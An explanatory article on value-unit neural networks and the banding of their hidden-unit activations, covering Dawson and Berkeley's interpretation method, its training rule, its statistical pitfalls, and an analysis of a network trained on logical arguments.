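# Banding in the hidden-unit activations of value-unit networks

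## Value units and the networks built from them

Banding is a pattern in the activity of hidden units, which lie between the inputs and outputs of an artificial neural network. In some networks, when one hidden unit's responses to all the items in the training set are plotted by strength, they fall into separate clusters, or bands. István Berkeley, Michael Dawson and three colleagues described the effect in *Density Plots of Hidden Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (1995), after training a small network to judge simple logical arguments. Most bands contained arguments that shared a property, such as the same connective, so the researchers could use the plots to work out how the network solved the problems and compare its solution with the rules of logic.

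Each unit in their network responded strongly to a narrow range of input and hardly at all to input above or below that range. Dawson calls this kind of unit a value unit. The standard unit of the period turned on when its input passed a threshold and stayed on for higher inputs.

### Layers, weights and training

An artificial neural network is a computer simulation of many simple processing units that pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection multiplies the number it carries by a positive or negative weight. A unit's net input is the sum of the weighted signals that reach it. A fixed formula, the activation function, turns the net input into the unit's activation, usually a number between 0 and 1, which the unit sends on. In a layered network, signals run in one direction, from input units through hidden units to output units. Dawson's chapter *Artificial Neural Networks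 and Music* (2018) describes a network with 12 input units, one for each note of the octave, seven hidden units and 12 output units. Given the notes of one chord, the network produces the next chord in a progression.

Training sets the network's weights, which start as small random numbers, so its first answers are poor. The trainer presents a pattern for which the right answer is known, subtracts each output unit's activation from its target, and uses the differences to adjust the weights a little. Medler and Dawson (1994), in *Training redundant artificial neural networks*, describe this as a descent over a surface on which each point is a possible setting of the weights and the height is the network's error. Each adjustment is a step downhill, and the learning rate sets the length of the step. One pass through all the patterns is called a sweep, or epoch, and training may take thousands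 of them.

Hidden units are harder to train because the trainer has no target for them. Bernard Widrow, a leading figure in the field before 1970, recalled that his group gave up on neural networks after failing to find a way to train several layers. Backpropagation solved the problem by sending the output errors backwards through the same weights. It calculates a hidden unit's error by multiplying each output unit's error by the weight that connects the two units, adding the results, and multiplying the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's activation function. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described the procedure in *Learning Internal Representations* (1986) as the "generalized delta rule"; Parker had independently derived a similar one the year before. Hinton wrote in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* that the procedure was attractive because hidden units come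 to represent important features of the task. The designer does not choose these features and may not know what they are.

### The complaint that trained networks were unreadable

A researcher can inspect every weight in a trained network, such as the 168 in the chord network. But the effect of each weight depends on the other weights and on the nonlinear activation function at each unit the signal passes through, so a list of weights explains very little about how the network works.

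Around 1990, several researchers wrote that trained networks were hard to understand. Some of them were connectionists, who model the mind with such networks. Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky, in a 1989 paper on making networks smaller, compared them to brains because when you look inside either, "all you can see is a big pile of goo". Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, cites this alongside Robinson's 1992 remark that researchers might have to accept mature networks as inexplicable. Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, cite Seidenberg's complaint that connectionist models obscure theoretical ideas when they should clarify them.

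In 1991 Michael McCloskey argued that a trained network nobody can analyse in detail is not a theory of a human cognitive function, a simulation of such a theory, or even a demonstration of a theoretical point. *Artificial Neural Networks and Music* supports him with what Dutton and Starbuck had called Bonini's paradox, in which a simulation is as hard to understand as the thing it simulates and so does not help its maker understand that thing. Showing that the network performs the task adds little, because networks with hidden units are so powerful in principle that it should surprise no one when one of them learns something. On this view, the only new thing to learn from a network is *how* it solves the problem, and finding that out requires analysing its internal structure.

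The philosopher William Bechtel warned in 1994 that searching a network for the equivalents of symbolic operations could distract researchers from whatever was most worth seeing in it. Bechtel was objecting to only one kind of interpretation, though, and any kind that worked would answer McCloskey's argument. Dawson's group at the University of Alberta took that argument as a reason to concentrate on a type of network that they found easier to interpret.

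### A unit with two thresholds

The standard unit of the period, the sigmoid unit, has a logistic activation function:

a = 1 / (1 + exp(−(net − θ)))

Here θ acts as a threshold. Activation is 0.5 when the net input equals θ, and it approaches 1 as the net input rises above θ and 0 as it falls below. Once activation is close to 1, more input barely changes it. With θ at 0, for example, net inputs of 6 and 600 give practically the same activation.

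The value unit replaces this curve with a Gaussian:

G(net) = exp(−π(net − μ)²)

Activation is 1 when the net input equals μ and falls on both sides, reaching one half at a distance of about 0.47 from μ and 0.05 at about 0.98. Dawson (2008), in *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning*, gives the curve's standard deviation as 1, but with π in the exponent it is about 0.40. The width is fixed, but larger weights can still make the unit more selective by spreading the patterns' net inputs further apart.

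Dawson took the name "value unit" from a 1986 paper by Ballard. The name refers to one way of representing a quantity, which is distinguished from using variable units. Walters (1987) also discusses this distinction in *Properties of Connectionist Variable Representations*. In a variable-unit scheme, one unit represents the whole quantity, and its activation rises as the quantity grows. In a value-unit scheme, each unit represents one value or a small range of values, and other units cover the rest. A Gaussian unit suits the second scheme because it turns on only when its net input is at or near a particular value.

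The advantage of changing the curve is easiest to see in exclusive-or, the problem of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single sigmoid unit cannot solve it. Suppose the unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and counts as on when its net input exceeds θ. With both inputs off, the net input is 0 and the unit must stay off, so θ cannot be negative. With one input on, the unit must come on, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. Their sum then also exceeds θ, so the unit wrongly comes on when both inputs are on.

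A single value unit with both weights and μ set to 1 does not have this difficulty, because its net input is 1 above μ when both inputs are active and 1 below μ when neither is. Dawson also reports a unit that learned the problem in 50 sweeps, with both weights at −0.87 and μ at −0.86. The table gives the outputs of both units, calculated from these values.

| Inputs | Target | Net input, weights set by hand | Output | Net input, learned weights | Output |
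|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.87 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.87 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.04 | −1.74 | 0.09 |

The learned solution is the first one with its signs reversed and its weights slightly smaller. If the four input patterns are the corners of a square, a sigmoid unit makes one straight cut across the square, while a value unit makes two parallel cuts and responds to the patterns between them. The usual way to get a second cut is to add hidden units, but Dawson gets it from the activation function.

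### The learning rule of 1992

The Gaussian brings a problem of its own, which comes from its slope:

G′(net) = −2π(net − μ) G(net)

Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the unit's error, multiplied by this slope and by the signal on the connection. Suppose a pattern should turn the unit on but produces a net input 2 away from μ. The activation is then about 0.0000035 and the slope about 0.00004 in size, so the weights barely change even though the error is nearly as large as possible. Meanwhile, any pattern that should leave the unit off but falls on the flank of the curve changes the weights in a way that moves its net input further from μ. Training can therefore end with the unit off for every pattern.

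An output unit that never comes on can still do fairly well by the ordinary measure of error. In a network that Dawson trained to name 12 types of chord, most of the output units should come on for only 12 of the 144 training patterns. Such a unit is right about the other 132 if it never comes on.

Dawson and Schopflocher (1992), in *Modifying the Generalized Delta Rule to Train Networks of Non-monotonic Processors for Pattern Classification*, dealt with this by adding a second term to the error. As Dawson restates it, the quantity to minimize is

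E = ΣΣ (t − a)² + ΣΣ t(net − μ)²

where t is an output unit's target, a is its activation, and the sums run over all patterns and all output units. The first term is the usual squared error. The second measures how far the net input lies from μ, but only for patterns that should turn the unit on, since a target of 0 makes it vanish. The change in a weight becomes

Δw = η(δ − ε) × input, with δ = (t − a)G′(net) and ε = t(net − μ)

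where η is the learning rate. In the example above, where the net input was 2 away from μ, ε is 2 in size, more than 40,000 times as large as δ. The pull towards μ now grows with distance, where before it died out. For a pattern with a target of 1 both terms reach zero at the same place, net = μ, so the addition gives training a usable slope without changing what counts as a correct answer. The same rule can train μ too, as if it were the weight from an extra input unit that is always on.

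The added term needs a target, which hidden units don't have. It affects a hidden value unit only indirectly, through the errors that come back from the output layer, and the unit's own slope still multiplies those errors. A hidden unit whose net input is far from μ for every pattern stays stuck, so the starting values matter. For the chord-naming network in *Classifying Extended Tetrachords*, Dawson drew the starting weights from between −0.1 and 0.1 and set every μ to 0. Each chord switches on four input units, so every hidden unit's net input starts within 0.4 of μ for every chord. Its activation is therefore at least 0.6, which is on the part of the curve where learning works.

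Training stopped when every output unit scored a "hit" on every pattern, meaning an activation of at least 0.9 for a target of 1 and at most 0.1 for a target of 0. A value unit's activation is at least 0.9 when its net input is within about 0.18 of μ, and at most 0.1 when its net input is at least 0.86 away from μ. The exclusive-or unit in the table only just meets the 0.1 limit.

### Speed, size and generalization

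The Alberta group claimed that value units have practical advantages besides readability. Dawson and Medler list faster learning when no single straight cut separates the classes, better generalization, and better scaling to larger problems. Berkeley more cautiously reports "some evidence" for faster learning and better generalization under certain conditions. *Artificial Neural Networks and Music* claims that value-unit networks learn faster on many problems and tend to need fewer hidden units when a problem is complex. All three cite the 1992 paper in support, and none gives figures with the claim.

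Dawson and Medler also cite a 1994 paper by Medler and Dawson, which is mainly about redundancy. It describes networks built from several copies of a smaller network. These learned parity (deciding whether the number of active inputs is odd) much faster than single networks did, and never failed to learn it. Because the experiment compared several copies with one, it does not show that a Gaussian learns faster than a sigmoid.

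The claim about size has a geometrical basis, which the parity problem illustrates. If a network has seven inputs and every connection to the hidden layer has a weight of 1, each hidden unit's net input is the number of active inputs. Four hidden value units with μ at 1, 3, 5 and 7 are then enough, because exactly one of them turns on fully when the count is odd and none does when it is even. An output value unit with weights of 1 and μ at 1 completes the network. The usual construction with sigmoid units needs seven hidden units, one for each input. Training may still fail to find a small solution, or take a long time to find it. The chord-naming network, with seven hidden value units, needed 7,236 sweeps.

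I would expect generalization, that is, correct answers to patterns left out of training, to be the least secure of the claims.

 

The shape of the curve does not show whether the claim is true. An unfamiliar pattern that shifts the net input by 1 turns a value unit from fully on to off, while a sigmoid unit well past its threshold would hardly change. The chord-naming network cannot test the claim either, because its training set contains all 12 types of chord in all 12 keys, leaving no new chords to try.

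### The difference from radial basis units

Value units resemble radial basis units, which Broomhead and Lowe introduced in 1988 and which are also Gaussian. A radial basis unit's activation depends on the distance between the input pattern and the unit's centre, a point in the input space, whereas a value unit's activation depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. The patterns that excite a radial basis unit therefore lie in a ball around its centre, while those that excite a value unit lie in a flat slab that extends without limit in every direction that leaves the weighted sum unchanged. For example, a value unit with both weights at 1 and μ at 1 has an activation of 1 for the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4).

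A single value unit can compute exclusive-or, but a single radial basis unit cannot. The squared distances from any point in the plane to two opposite corners of a square have the same sum as those to the other two corners. So no centre can be closer to both (1, 0) and (0, 1) than to either (0, 0) or (1, 1).

The designer of a radial basis network commonly picks the centres first, by sampling the training patterns or clustering them, and then fits the output weights by least squares. Training a value-unit network instead adjusts the weights of both layers together to reduce the error.

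The slab matters more than the training for interpreting the result. A distance depends on every input, but an input with a weight of zero has no effect on a weighted sum, and inputs with opposite weights can cancel. Patterns that differ in many respects can therefore produce the same net input, and the same activation, in a value unit. When Dawson plotted such activations in *Classifying Extended Tetrachords*, they fell into bands for almost all of the hidden units.

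## How the plots are made and the bands read

Getting from a trained network to a list of properties takes five steps, which Berkeley sets out as a recipe:

1. Train a network of value units on the problem.
2. Freeze the weights, present every training pattern again, and record each hidden unit's activation.
3. Draw a jittered density plot for each hidden unit.
4. Mark the bands in each plot.
5. Find each band's definite features, which are the input properties that all its patterns share.

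A computer can carry out the first three steps without help. Marking the bands takes judgement, and the researcher's choice of boundaries affects which features turn up in the last step.

### Recording the hidden units

The training criterion, a hit on every pattern, applies only to the output units, so it does not force the hidden units' activations into bands.

The weights have to stay fixed during recording so that all the activations come from the same network. Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, trained a network to answer questions about family relationships and adjusted its weights after every pattern. Activations recorded during a training sweep would have come from a slightly different network for each pattern.

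Berkeley compares the recording step to single-cell recording, in which a physiologist uses an electrode to measure how one neuron fires while an animal receives different stimuli. Dawson and Medler call the recording step "wiretapping". A network is much easier to record from than a brain, since the researcher can measure every unit's response to every pattern, without noise. But both kinds of recording show only what excites a unit, not what later units do with its signal.

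The recordings also cover only the patterns the researcher presents. Berkeley and colleagues used all 576 patterns in their logic network's training set. The network's 14 input units allow 16,384 combinations of on and off, though many would not encode a sensible problem. A gap in a plot means that no training pattern produced an activation in that range, but some other input might.

Researchers usually analyse one trained network, and different random starting weights could have led to a different solution. In *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music*, Dawson (2018) treats each network as an individual subject and acknowledges that it may not be typical. But he reports that he and students on his course have examined the weights of many networks trained on the same musical tasks and repeatedly found similar structures. He does not say how many networks they examined, and he accepts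 that other solutions may exist. He also looks for the smallest number of hidden units that can learn a task, because smaller networks are easier to interpret.

### Drawing the plot

A jittered density plot has one dot for each pattern. The dot's horizontal position is the hidden unit's activation for that pattern, and its vertical position is random. Without the randomness, patterns with the same activation would land on the same spot and look like a single dot. Piercey and Dawson credit the plot to a 1983 work by the statisticians Chambers, Cleveland, Kleiner and Tukey.

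A histogram can display the same activations. *Observing Hidden Unit Activations* (Gunay, 2000), part of a manual for network-analysis software, describes both the histogram and the jittered plot. A histogram makes it easier to see how many patterns lie in each range, but a gap narrower than one of its bins can disappear. The jittered plot has no bins, but the dots in a crowded band are hard to count.

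Gunay's software can plot a unit's net input as well as its activation, and for a value unit the two plots may look quite different. Take the hidden unit from the seven-input parity network described earlier that has weights of 1 and μ at 3. Across all 128 possible patterns, its net inputs form eight columns, one for each number of active inputs from 0 to 7. Its activations form only three groups:

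| Active inputs | Activation | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 35 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.04 | 56 |
| 0, 1, 5, 6 or 7 | practically 0 | 37 |

Because the Gaussian is symmetric, patterns with two active inputs fall in the same group as patterns with four. On a plot that runs from 0 to 1, a researcher might well mark the two lower groups as a single band.

The band near zero activation, or zero band, therefore tends to be a mixture of patterns. Berkeley reports that bands without definite features were common near zero in the logic network, and that his group took them to contain all the patterns that the unit's other bands were not sensitive to.

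### Definite features

Berkeley defines two kinds of definite feature. A *unary* definite feature is an input bit that has the same value in every pattern in the band. A *binary* definite feature is a pair of input bits whose correlation across the band is +1 (always equal) or −1 (always opposite).

Suppose a band contains these four patterns:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
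| First pattern | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second pattern | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third pattern | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth pattern | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Bit 1 is always on, which is a unary feature. Bits 3 and 4 are always opposite, which is a binary feature. Bit 2 is free because it is on in half the patterns and is uncorrelated with bits 3 and 4. Its correlation with bit 1 is undefined, since the formula divides by both bits' standard deviations and bit 1's is zero. For the same reason, two constant bits count as two unary features and do not add a binary one.

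The researcher needs only means, standard deviations and correlations for this step. In *Analysis on the Input Sets*, Gunay (2000) describes a display that shows each input as a diamond, centred on its mean and as tall as its standard deviation, above a coloured grid of correlations. In an example with six inputs, inputs 1, 4 and 5 are always on, and inputs 2 and 6 are always equal. The display also helps the researcher spot near misses. A bit that is on in 99 patterns out of 100 is not a definite feature, but a researcher would probably want to know about it.

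Every pattern in a band has the band's definite features, but patterns outside the band may have them too. If the fourth pattern in the table fell into another band, the remaining three would still have the same definite features, and the fourth would share them. A simple check is to count the patterns in the whole training set that have all these features and compare that number with the size of the band.

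The researcher still has to work out what the bits mean, which depends on how the designer encoded the problem. For example, if two bits represent each of four letters, "these two letters are the same" takes two binary features, one for each pair of corresponding bits.

### Where one band ends and the next begins

Berkeley calls the marking of bands "arguably the most crucial step" in the method, but his recipe gives no minimum width for a gap or minimum number of patterns for a band. In Gunay's software, the user marks the bands by dragging separators along the plot. This works well enough when wide gaps separate the clusters, but two people could reasonably disagree about a few dots scattered between clusters.

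A small disagreement can change the result a lot. Adding the pattern 0011 to the band in the table removes both definite features, because the new pattern has bit 1 off and bits 3 and 4 equal. Splitting the band so that the first two patterns form one band and the last two another adds a definite feature to each, because bit 2 becomes constant within them.

Splitting a band never destroys the regularities in it. A constant bit stays constant in each part, and two bits that were always equal or opposite stay that way, though they may also become constant. Smaller bands therefore tend to have more definite features, and in a band of one pattern every bit is constant. A researcher who moved the boundaries until the bands became interpretable would almost certainly succeed, so it is safer to set the boundaries before calculating any features.

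The manual's alternative is k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting points into groups. Each pattern is a point whose coordinates are the hidden units' activations. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k centres among the points. It then assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The researcher can then look for definite features in the groups, as in bands.

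*k-Means Clustering Analysis* (Gunay, 2000) recommends using an algorithm to sort patterns by their activations in all the hidden units at once, because doing this by hand becomes impossible when there are many units. Even ten units with three bands each allow 59,049 combinations of bands.

Clustering removes the need to draw boundaries by hand, but the researcher still has to choose k, and different starting positions for the centres can lead to different groups. The procedure also returns k groups whether or not the data has gaps, whereas a jittered plot of evenly spread activations would show no bands. Because a cluster depends on the whole hidden layer, its features do not show what any single unit responds to, so the separate plots are better for that question.

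### Regularities that the definition misses

Definite features cover constant bits and relations between two bits. Many simple rules are of neither kind.

One example is a rule containing "or". If a band contains every pattern in which bit 1, bit 2 or both are on, then neither bit is constant and their correlation is only −0.5. The two-bit code for letters has a similar limitation. Two binary features together express that two letters are the same, but no definite feature expresses that they are different, because different letters may differ in the first bit, the second bit or both.

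A relation among three bits can be undetectable from the frequency of each bit and the correlations between pairs. For example, 000, 011, 101 and 110 are the three-bit patterns with an even number of active bits. Across these four patterns, each bit is on half the time and every pair has a correlation of zero, just as in the full set of eight.

This matters for value units because they respond to sums, so a band can follow a rule without having definite features. In the parity example, the band at full activation contains the 35 patterns with exactly three active inputs. Each input is on in 15 of them, and every pair of inputs has a correlation of about −0.17. The band has no definite features, but anyone who knew the weights could describe it in a few words.

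The Alberta researchers went beyond the definition when they needed to. Dawson and Medler described one band of mushrooms partly with if-then statements, and Piercey and Dawson described many of their bands as lists of alternatives. These descriptions can be accurate, but they are weaker evidence that a band has a meaning, because a long enough list of alternatives can describe any group of patterns. A description is more convincing when it is much shorter than a list of the band's members.

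### Features that arise by chance

A small group of patterns may share a property by accident. The risk is easy to calculate if every bit is on half the time and independent of the others. The first pattern in a band of n can have either value for a given bit, and each of the other n − 1 patterns matches it with probability one half. The probability that the bit is constant is therefore

P = 2^(1−n)

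The same formula gives the probability that two particular bits are always equal or always opposite, because the first pattern sets the relation and the others must match it. With 14 input bits, each bit could give a unary feature and each of the 91 pairs could give a binary one. The table shows the expected number of accidental features in a band.

| Patterns in the band | Unary | Binary |
|---|---|---|
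| 4 | 1.8 | 11.4 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 0.007 | 0.04 |

The binary column includes pairs in which both bits happen to be constant, although Berkeley's definition leaves them out. Excluding them lowers the figure for four patterns to about 10 and makes little difference to the others.

One of the bands Berkeley reports for the logic network contains only 12 patterns. On these assumptions, a band of that size would be unlikely to have even one accidental feature. A band of four patterns would have about a dozen accidental features, and a researcher could easily build a plausible story from them.

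Real training sets, however, have structure that can make shared features much more common. One reason is how the designer encodes the inputs. Piercey and Dawson used 12 input units to represent 12 family relationships, with exactly one on in each pattern. If all the relationships were equally common, a random group of 12 patterns would leave about four of these units off throughout. Each would count as a unary feature, whereas the formula for balanced bits predicts almost none. Similarly, two input units that represent a yes-or-no property with opposite values will form a binary feature in every band where the property varies, whatever the hidden unit does.

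Training sets can also contain near copies. Piercey and Dawson asked the same 52 questions about each of six families with identical trees. Each of their smallest bands contains six patterns, which are one question repeated for the six families, so every bit that does not encode the family is constant within the band. Such a band is good evidence that the family does not affect the unit's response, but it does not show that every constant bit does.

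A fairer comparison would draw many random groups of the same size from the actual training set and count the definite features in each. Even this would probably underestimate how many features arise without learning, because a unit with random weights would also group some similar patterns together. Patterns that share a heavily weighted bit tend to have similar net inputs. Applying the procedure to networks with random weights would give a baseline for how many definite features come from the inputs and the activation function alone.

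## The logic network of 1995

The Alberta group took its network's problems from *Connectionism and the Mind*, a textbook first published in 1991. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, who wrote it, had already trained a network of sigmoid units on these problems. In the second edition, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002) trace the idea to Bechtel's logic classes. Students who had read about an argument form and heard him explain it still confused it with similar forms, and error rates of 25% on simple tests were not unusual. Many of those who struggled copied out a template of each form and compared problems with it, and they needed the templates less with practice. Bechtel and Abrahamsen thought this looked like learning to recognize patterns, which networks do well.

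### The 576 arguments

Each problem is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. The network has to identify which of four types the argument is and judge whether it is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

| Type | Valid forms | Invalid forms |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If p then q; p; therefore q | If p then q; q; therefore p |
| Modus tollens | If p then q; not q; therefore not p | If p then q; not p; therefore not q |
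| Alternative syllogism | p or q; not p; therefore q | p or q; p; therefore not q |
| | p or q; not q; therefore p | p or q; q; therefore not p |
| Disjunctive syllogism | Not both p and q; p; therefore not q | Not both p and q; not p; therefore q |
| | Not both p and q; q; therefore not p | Not both p and q; not q; therefore p |

Logicians call the invalid form of modus ponens "affirming the consequent" and the invalid form of modus tollens "denying the antecedent". Bechtel and Abrahamsen acknowledge that they could just as well have assigned these two fallacies the other way round.

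To turn the forms into problems, they replaced p and q with two different letters from A to D, either of which could be negated. There are 12 ways to choose two letters in order and four ways to negate neither, one or both of them, so the 12 forms yield 12 × 12 × 4 = 576 problems.

Fourteen input units, each on or off, encode a problem. Every letter takes two units (01 for A, 10 for B, 11 for C and 00 for D), plus a unit that is on if the letter is negated. An argument contains four letters, two in the first premise and one each in the second premise and the conclusion, which accounts for 12 units. The other two encode the connective: 11 for IF...THEN, 01 for OR and 10 for NOT BOTH...AND. The invalid argument "If A then not C; not C; therefore A" has this code:

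| First letter | Connective | Second letter | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 01 | 11 | 1 11 | 1 11 | 0 01 |

A single negation unit cannot represent a double negation, so two negatives cancel. If q is "not C", then "not q" is simply C.

### How the sigmoid network did

Bechtel and Abrahamsen's own network had two layers of ten hidden sigmoid units and three output units, two for the type of argument and one for its validity. They divided the problems into three sets of 192, each with valid and invalid examples of every basic type. They counted an answer as correct if all three outputs were on the right side of 0.5, which would happen one time in eight by guessing.

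After 3,000 sweeps through the first set, the network answered all of its problems correctly. It also answered 139 of the 192 problems in the second set correctly, though it had not been trained on them. That is 72%, although the book gives 76%. After another 5,000 sweeps through both sets together, it made four errors on the 384 problems and answered 161 of the 192 problems in the third set correctly, or 84%. Bechtel and Abrahamsen compare this with the performance of their average students. But the network needed 576,000 training trials to master the first set, whereas even slow students need only a few hundred practice problems.

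*Natural Deduction in Connectionist Systems* (Bechtel, 1994) also describes a network trained to complete arguments with a part missing. Bechtel reports that it supplied the right premise or conclusion in 125 of 128 new problems. When the missing part was the type and validity, it was right in only 30 of 64. This surprised him because the other network had done much better at that task.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen did not analyse the hidden units, and they wrote that without such an analysis they could not determine how their network solved the problems.

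### The facts that settle an answer

In each of the 576 problems, one of the two letters in the first premise recurs in the second premise and the other recurs in the conclusion. Berkeley describes two letters as having the same sign if both are negated or neither is. Three facts are enough to determine a problem's answer: the connective, whether the first letter recurs in the second premise or the conclusion, and whether it has the same sign there as in the first premise.

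| Connective | Recurs in second premise, same sign | Recurs in second premise, opposite sign | Recurs in conclusion, same sign | Recurs in conclusion, opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF...THEN | Valid modus ponens | Invalid modus tollens | Invalid modus ponens | Valid modus tollens |
| OR | Invalid alternative syllogism | Valid alternative syllogism | Valid alternative syllogism | Invalid alternative syllogism |
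| NOT BOTH...AND | Valid disjunctive syllogism | Invalid disjunctive syllogism | Invalid disjunctive syllogism | Valid disjunctive syllogism |

Each of the 12 cells contains 48 problems. A network could solve all of them without checking whether the second letter is negated. Judging validity in general requires that check, because "If A then B; A; therefore not B" differs from valid modus ponens only in the sign of B, but the training set contains no argument of that form.

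### Hidden unit 8 and the connective

The Alberta network had the same inputs and outputs as the sigmoid network, but a single layer of ten hidden value units, numbered 0 to 9, was enough. Unit 8 is the easiest to interpret. Its jittered density plot has three clearly separate bands, each containing the 192 problems with one connective.

| Band | Mean activation | Distance of net input from μ | Connective |
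|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 1.06 | OR |
| B | 0.11 | 0.84 | IF...THEN |
| C | 0.82 | 0.25 | NOT BOTH...AND |

Berkeley gives the activations. The distances follow from solving the Gaussian for the net input:

|net − μ| = √(−ln a / π)

where a is the activation. The training set contains exactly 192 problems with each connective, so every band holds all the problems with its connective and no others. Berkeley calls the unit a "connective detector".

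Bands A and B are only 0.08 apart in the plot, but their net inputs differ by at least 0.22. They look close because the Gaussian is fairly flat that far from μ. The same difference in net input would change the activation by about 0.3 on the steep part of the curve. The two groups of problems may be even further apart, since the Gaussian is symmetric about μ. If the OR problems fall on one side of μ and the IF...THEN problems on the other, their net inputs are 1.9 apart. A plot of the net inputs would show whether the two groups fall on the same side.

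The output units receive the hidden units' activations, not their net inputs. For an output unit to score a hit both on a pattern that should turn it on and on one that should leave it off, its own net input must differ by at least 0.67 between the two. Unit 8 could produce this difference between OR and IF...THEN problems by itself only if its connection to the output unit had a weight of about 8 or more. A weight of about 1 would be enough to separate NOT BOTH...AND problems from the rest. Unless the trained weight was very large, unit 8 probably mainly detected NOT BOTH...AND problems, while other units distinguished OR from IF...THEN. Bechtel and Abrahamsen report that eight of the ten hidden units were sensitive to the connective, so several others could have done this.

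### Hidden unit 7 and a band made of two groups

Unit 7 also has three bands, near activations of 0.06, 0.54 and 0.99. IF...THEN and OR problems fall in the middle band. NOT BOTH...AND problems fall in the lowest band if the second letter is negated and in the highest if it is not. (Bechtel and Abrahamsen join these conditions with "and/or", but only "and" keeps the three bands separate.)

This looks like a unit that checks for a negation only when the connective is NOT BOTH...AND. A weighted sum cannot do that, because the input unit for the negation adds the same amount to the net input whatever the connective is. The Gaussian makes it possible. If the other inputs have little effect, the three activations are enough to work out roughly where each group of problems lies:

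| Connective | Second letter negated? | Net input minus μ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT BOTH...AND | No | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| NOT BOTH...AND | Yes | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| IF...THEN or OR | No | −0.44 | 0.54 |
| IF...THEN or OR | Yes | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Negating the second letter adds 0.89 to the net input in every case. For NOT BOTH...AND problems, this increase moves the net input from the peak of the curve to its tail. For the other problems, it moves the net input from one side of the peak to a point of almost the same height on the other side, so the activation barely changes. The same solution with all the signs reversed works equally well.

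The connective code makes the arrangement easy to learn. Its second bit is off only for NOT BOTH...AND, so a weight of about −0.5 on that input separates this connective from the other two. The middle band therefore consists of two groups with clearly different net inputs, although it looks like a single group in the plot.

### Hidden unit 3 and the limits of definite features

Berkeley writes that unit 8 was not typical. The bands of many other units had complicated sets of features, which differed so much from band to band that no single label suited the whole unit. He gives unit 3 as an example.

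| Band | Median activation | Patterns | Definite features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 456 | None |
| B | 0.81 | 12 | The connective is OR; the first letter is negated and recurs in the conclusion; the second letter recurs in the second premise; neither the second premise nor the conclusion is negated |
| C | 0.99 | 86 | The first letter recurs in the conclusion; the second letter recurs in the second premise |

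The pattern counts add up to 554, not 576. If the counts for bands A and B are right, band C should have 108 patterns. A misprint is plausible because each combination of argument form and choice of negations occurs with 12 pairs of letters, so a unit that responded only to whether letters match would put a multiple of 12 problems in each band. The counts 456, 12 and 108 are multiples of 12, but 86 is not.

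The features of band B describe a single kind of argument, "not A or B; B; therefore A", which is an invalid alternative syllogism. The training set has exactly 12 such arguments, counting every choice of letters, so the band contains all of them and nothing else. Their second letter is never negated, which is another definite feature, although Berkeley's shortened table omits it.

Band C is harder to describe. Its two features hold for 288 problems, half of the training set. Even if the band has 108 members and band B accounts for another 12, at least 168 problems with these features lie in the zero band. Some other property must therefore determine which of the 288 problems turn the unit on. It is probably some combination of connective and negations, but not one that makes any single bit constant across the band or any further pair of bits always equal or opposite.

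The two features of band C also reflect a single fact about the training problems, because whenever the first letter recurs in the conclusion, the second letter recurs in the second premise. A value unit can detect whether the first letter matches the conclusion's letter with only four connections. For example, the two inputs for the first letter could have weights of 1 and 2, and the two for the conclusion's letter weights of −1 and −2, with μ set to 0. If the letters match, their weighted inputs cancel and the activation is 1. If they differ, the net input is at least 1 away from μ and the activation is at most about 0.04.

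This unit has no connection to the second letter or the second premise, but its high band would still have both of band C's definite features, because the training set never has one without the other. The banding analysis alone therefore cannot show whether unit 3 compares one pair of letters or both.

### The modus ponens combination

Modus ponens could be identified from the hidden layer as a whole, but not from any single unit. All 48 valid modus ponens problems fell into band B of units 2, 7 and 8 and band A of the other seven units. (This follows Berkeley's list of the bands, but his text also puts unit 1 in band B.) This pattern is consistent with the units described above. IF...THEN problems fall in band B of unit 8 and in the middle band of unit 7. In valid modus ponens, the first letter recurs in the second premise, not the conclusion, which rules out bands B and C of unit 3.

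In units 3 and 8, the bands are lettered from lowest activation to highest. If the other units follow the same convention, a valid modus ponens problem puts most hidden units in their lowest bands. Low activity is still informative, because even though band A of unit 3 has no definite features, a problem that falls there cannot be one of those in bands B and C.

By collecting the definite features of the bands in the combination, the Alberta group arrived at what it called the network's "rule" for valid modus ponens. Berkeley sets it beside the textbook rule:

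| Condition | Textbook rule | Network's "rule" |
|---|---|---|
| The connective is IF...THEN | Yes | Yes |
| The first letter recurs in the second premise | Yes | Yes |
| The second letter recurs in the conclusion | Yes | Yes |
| The first letter has the same sign in the second premise | Yes | Yes |
| The second letter has the same sign in the conclusion | Yes | No |

He attributes the one missing condition to the restricted training set. The table of 12 cells shows that an IF...THEN problem that satisfies the conditions on the first letter can only be valid modus ponens, so the second letter's sign must match.

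Unit 7's activations support this explanation. Bechtel and Abrahamsen report that it was the only hidden unit sensitive to whether the second letter was negated. But in IF...THEN problems, unit 7 stays in its middle band either way. As far as the bands show, then, the hidden layer did not pass on the sign of the second letter in these problems, so the output units could not compare it with the sign of the conclusion.

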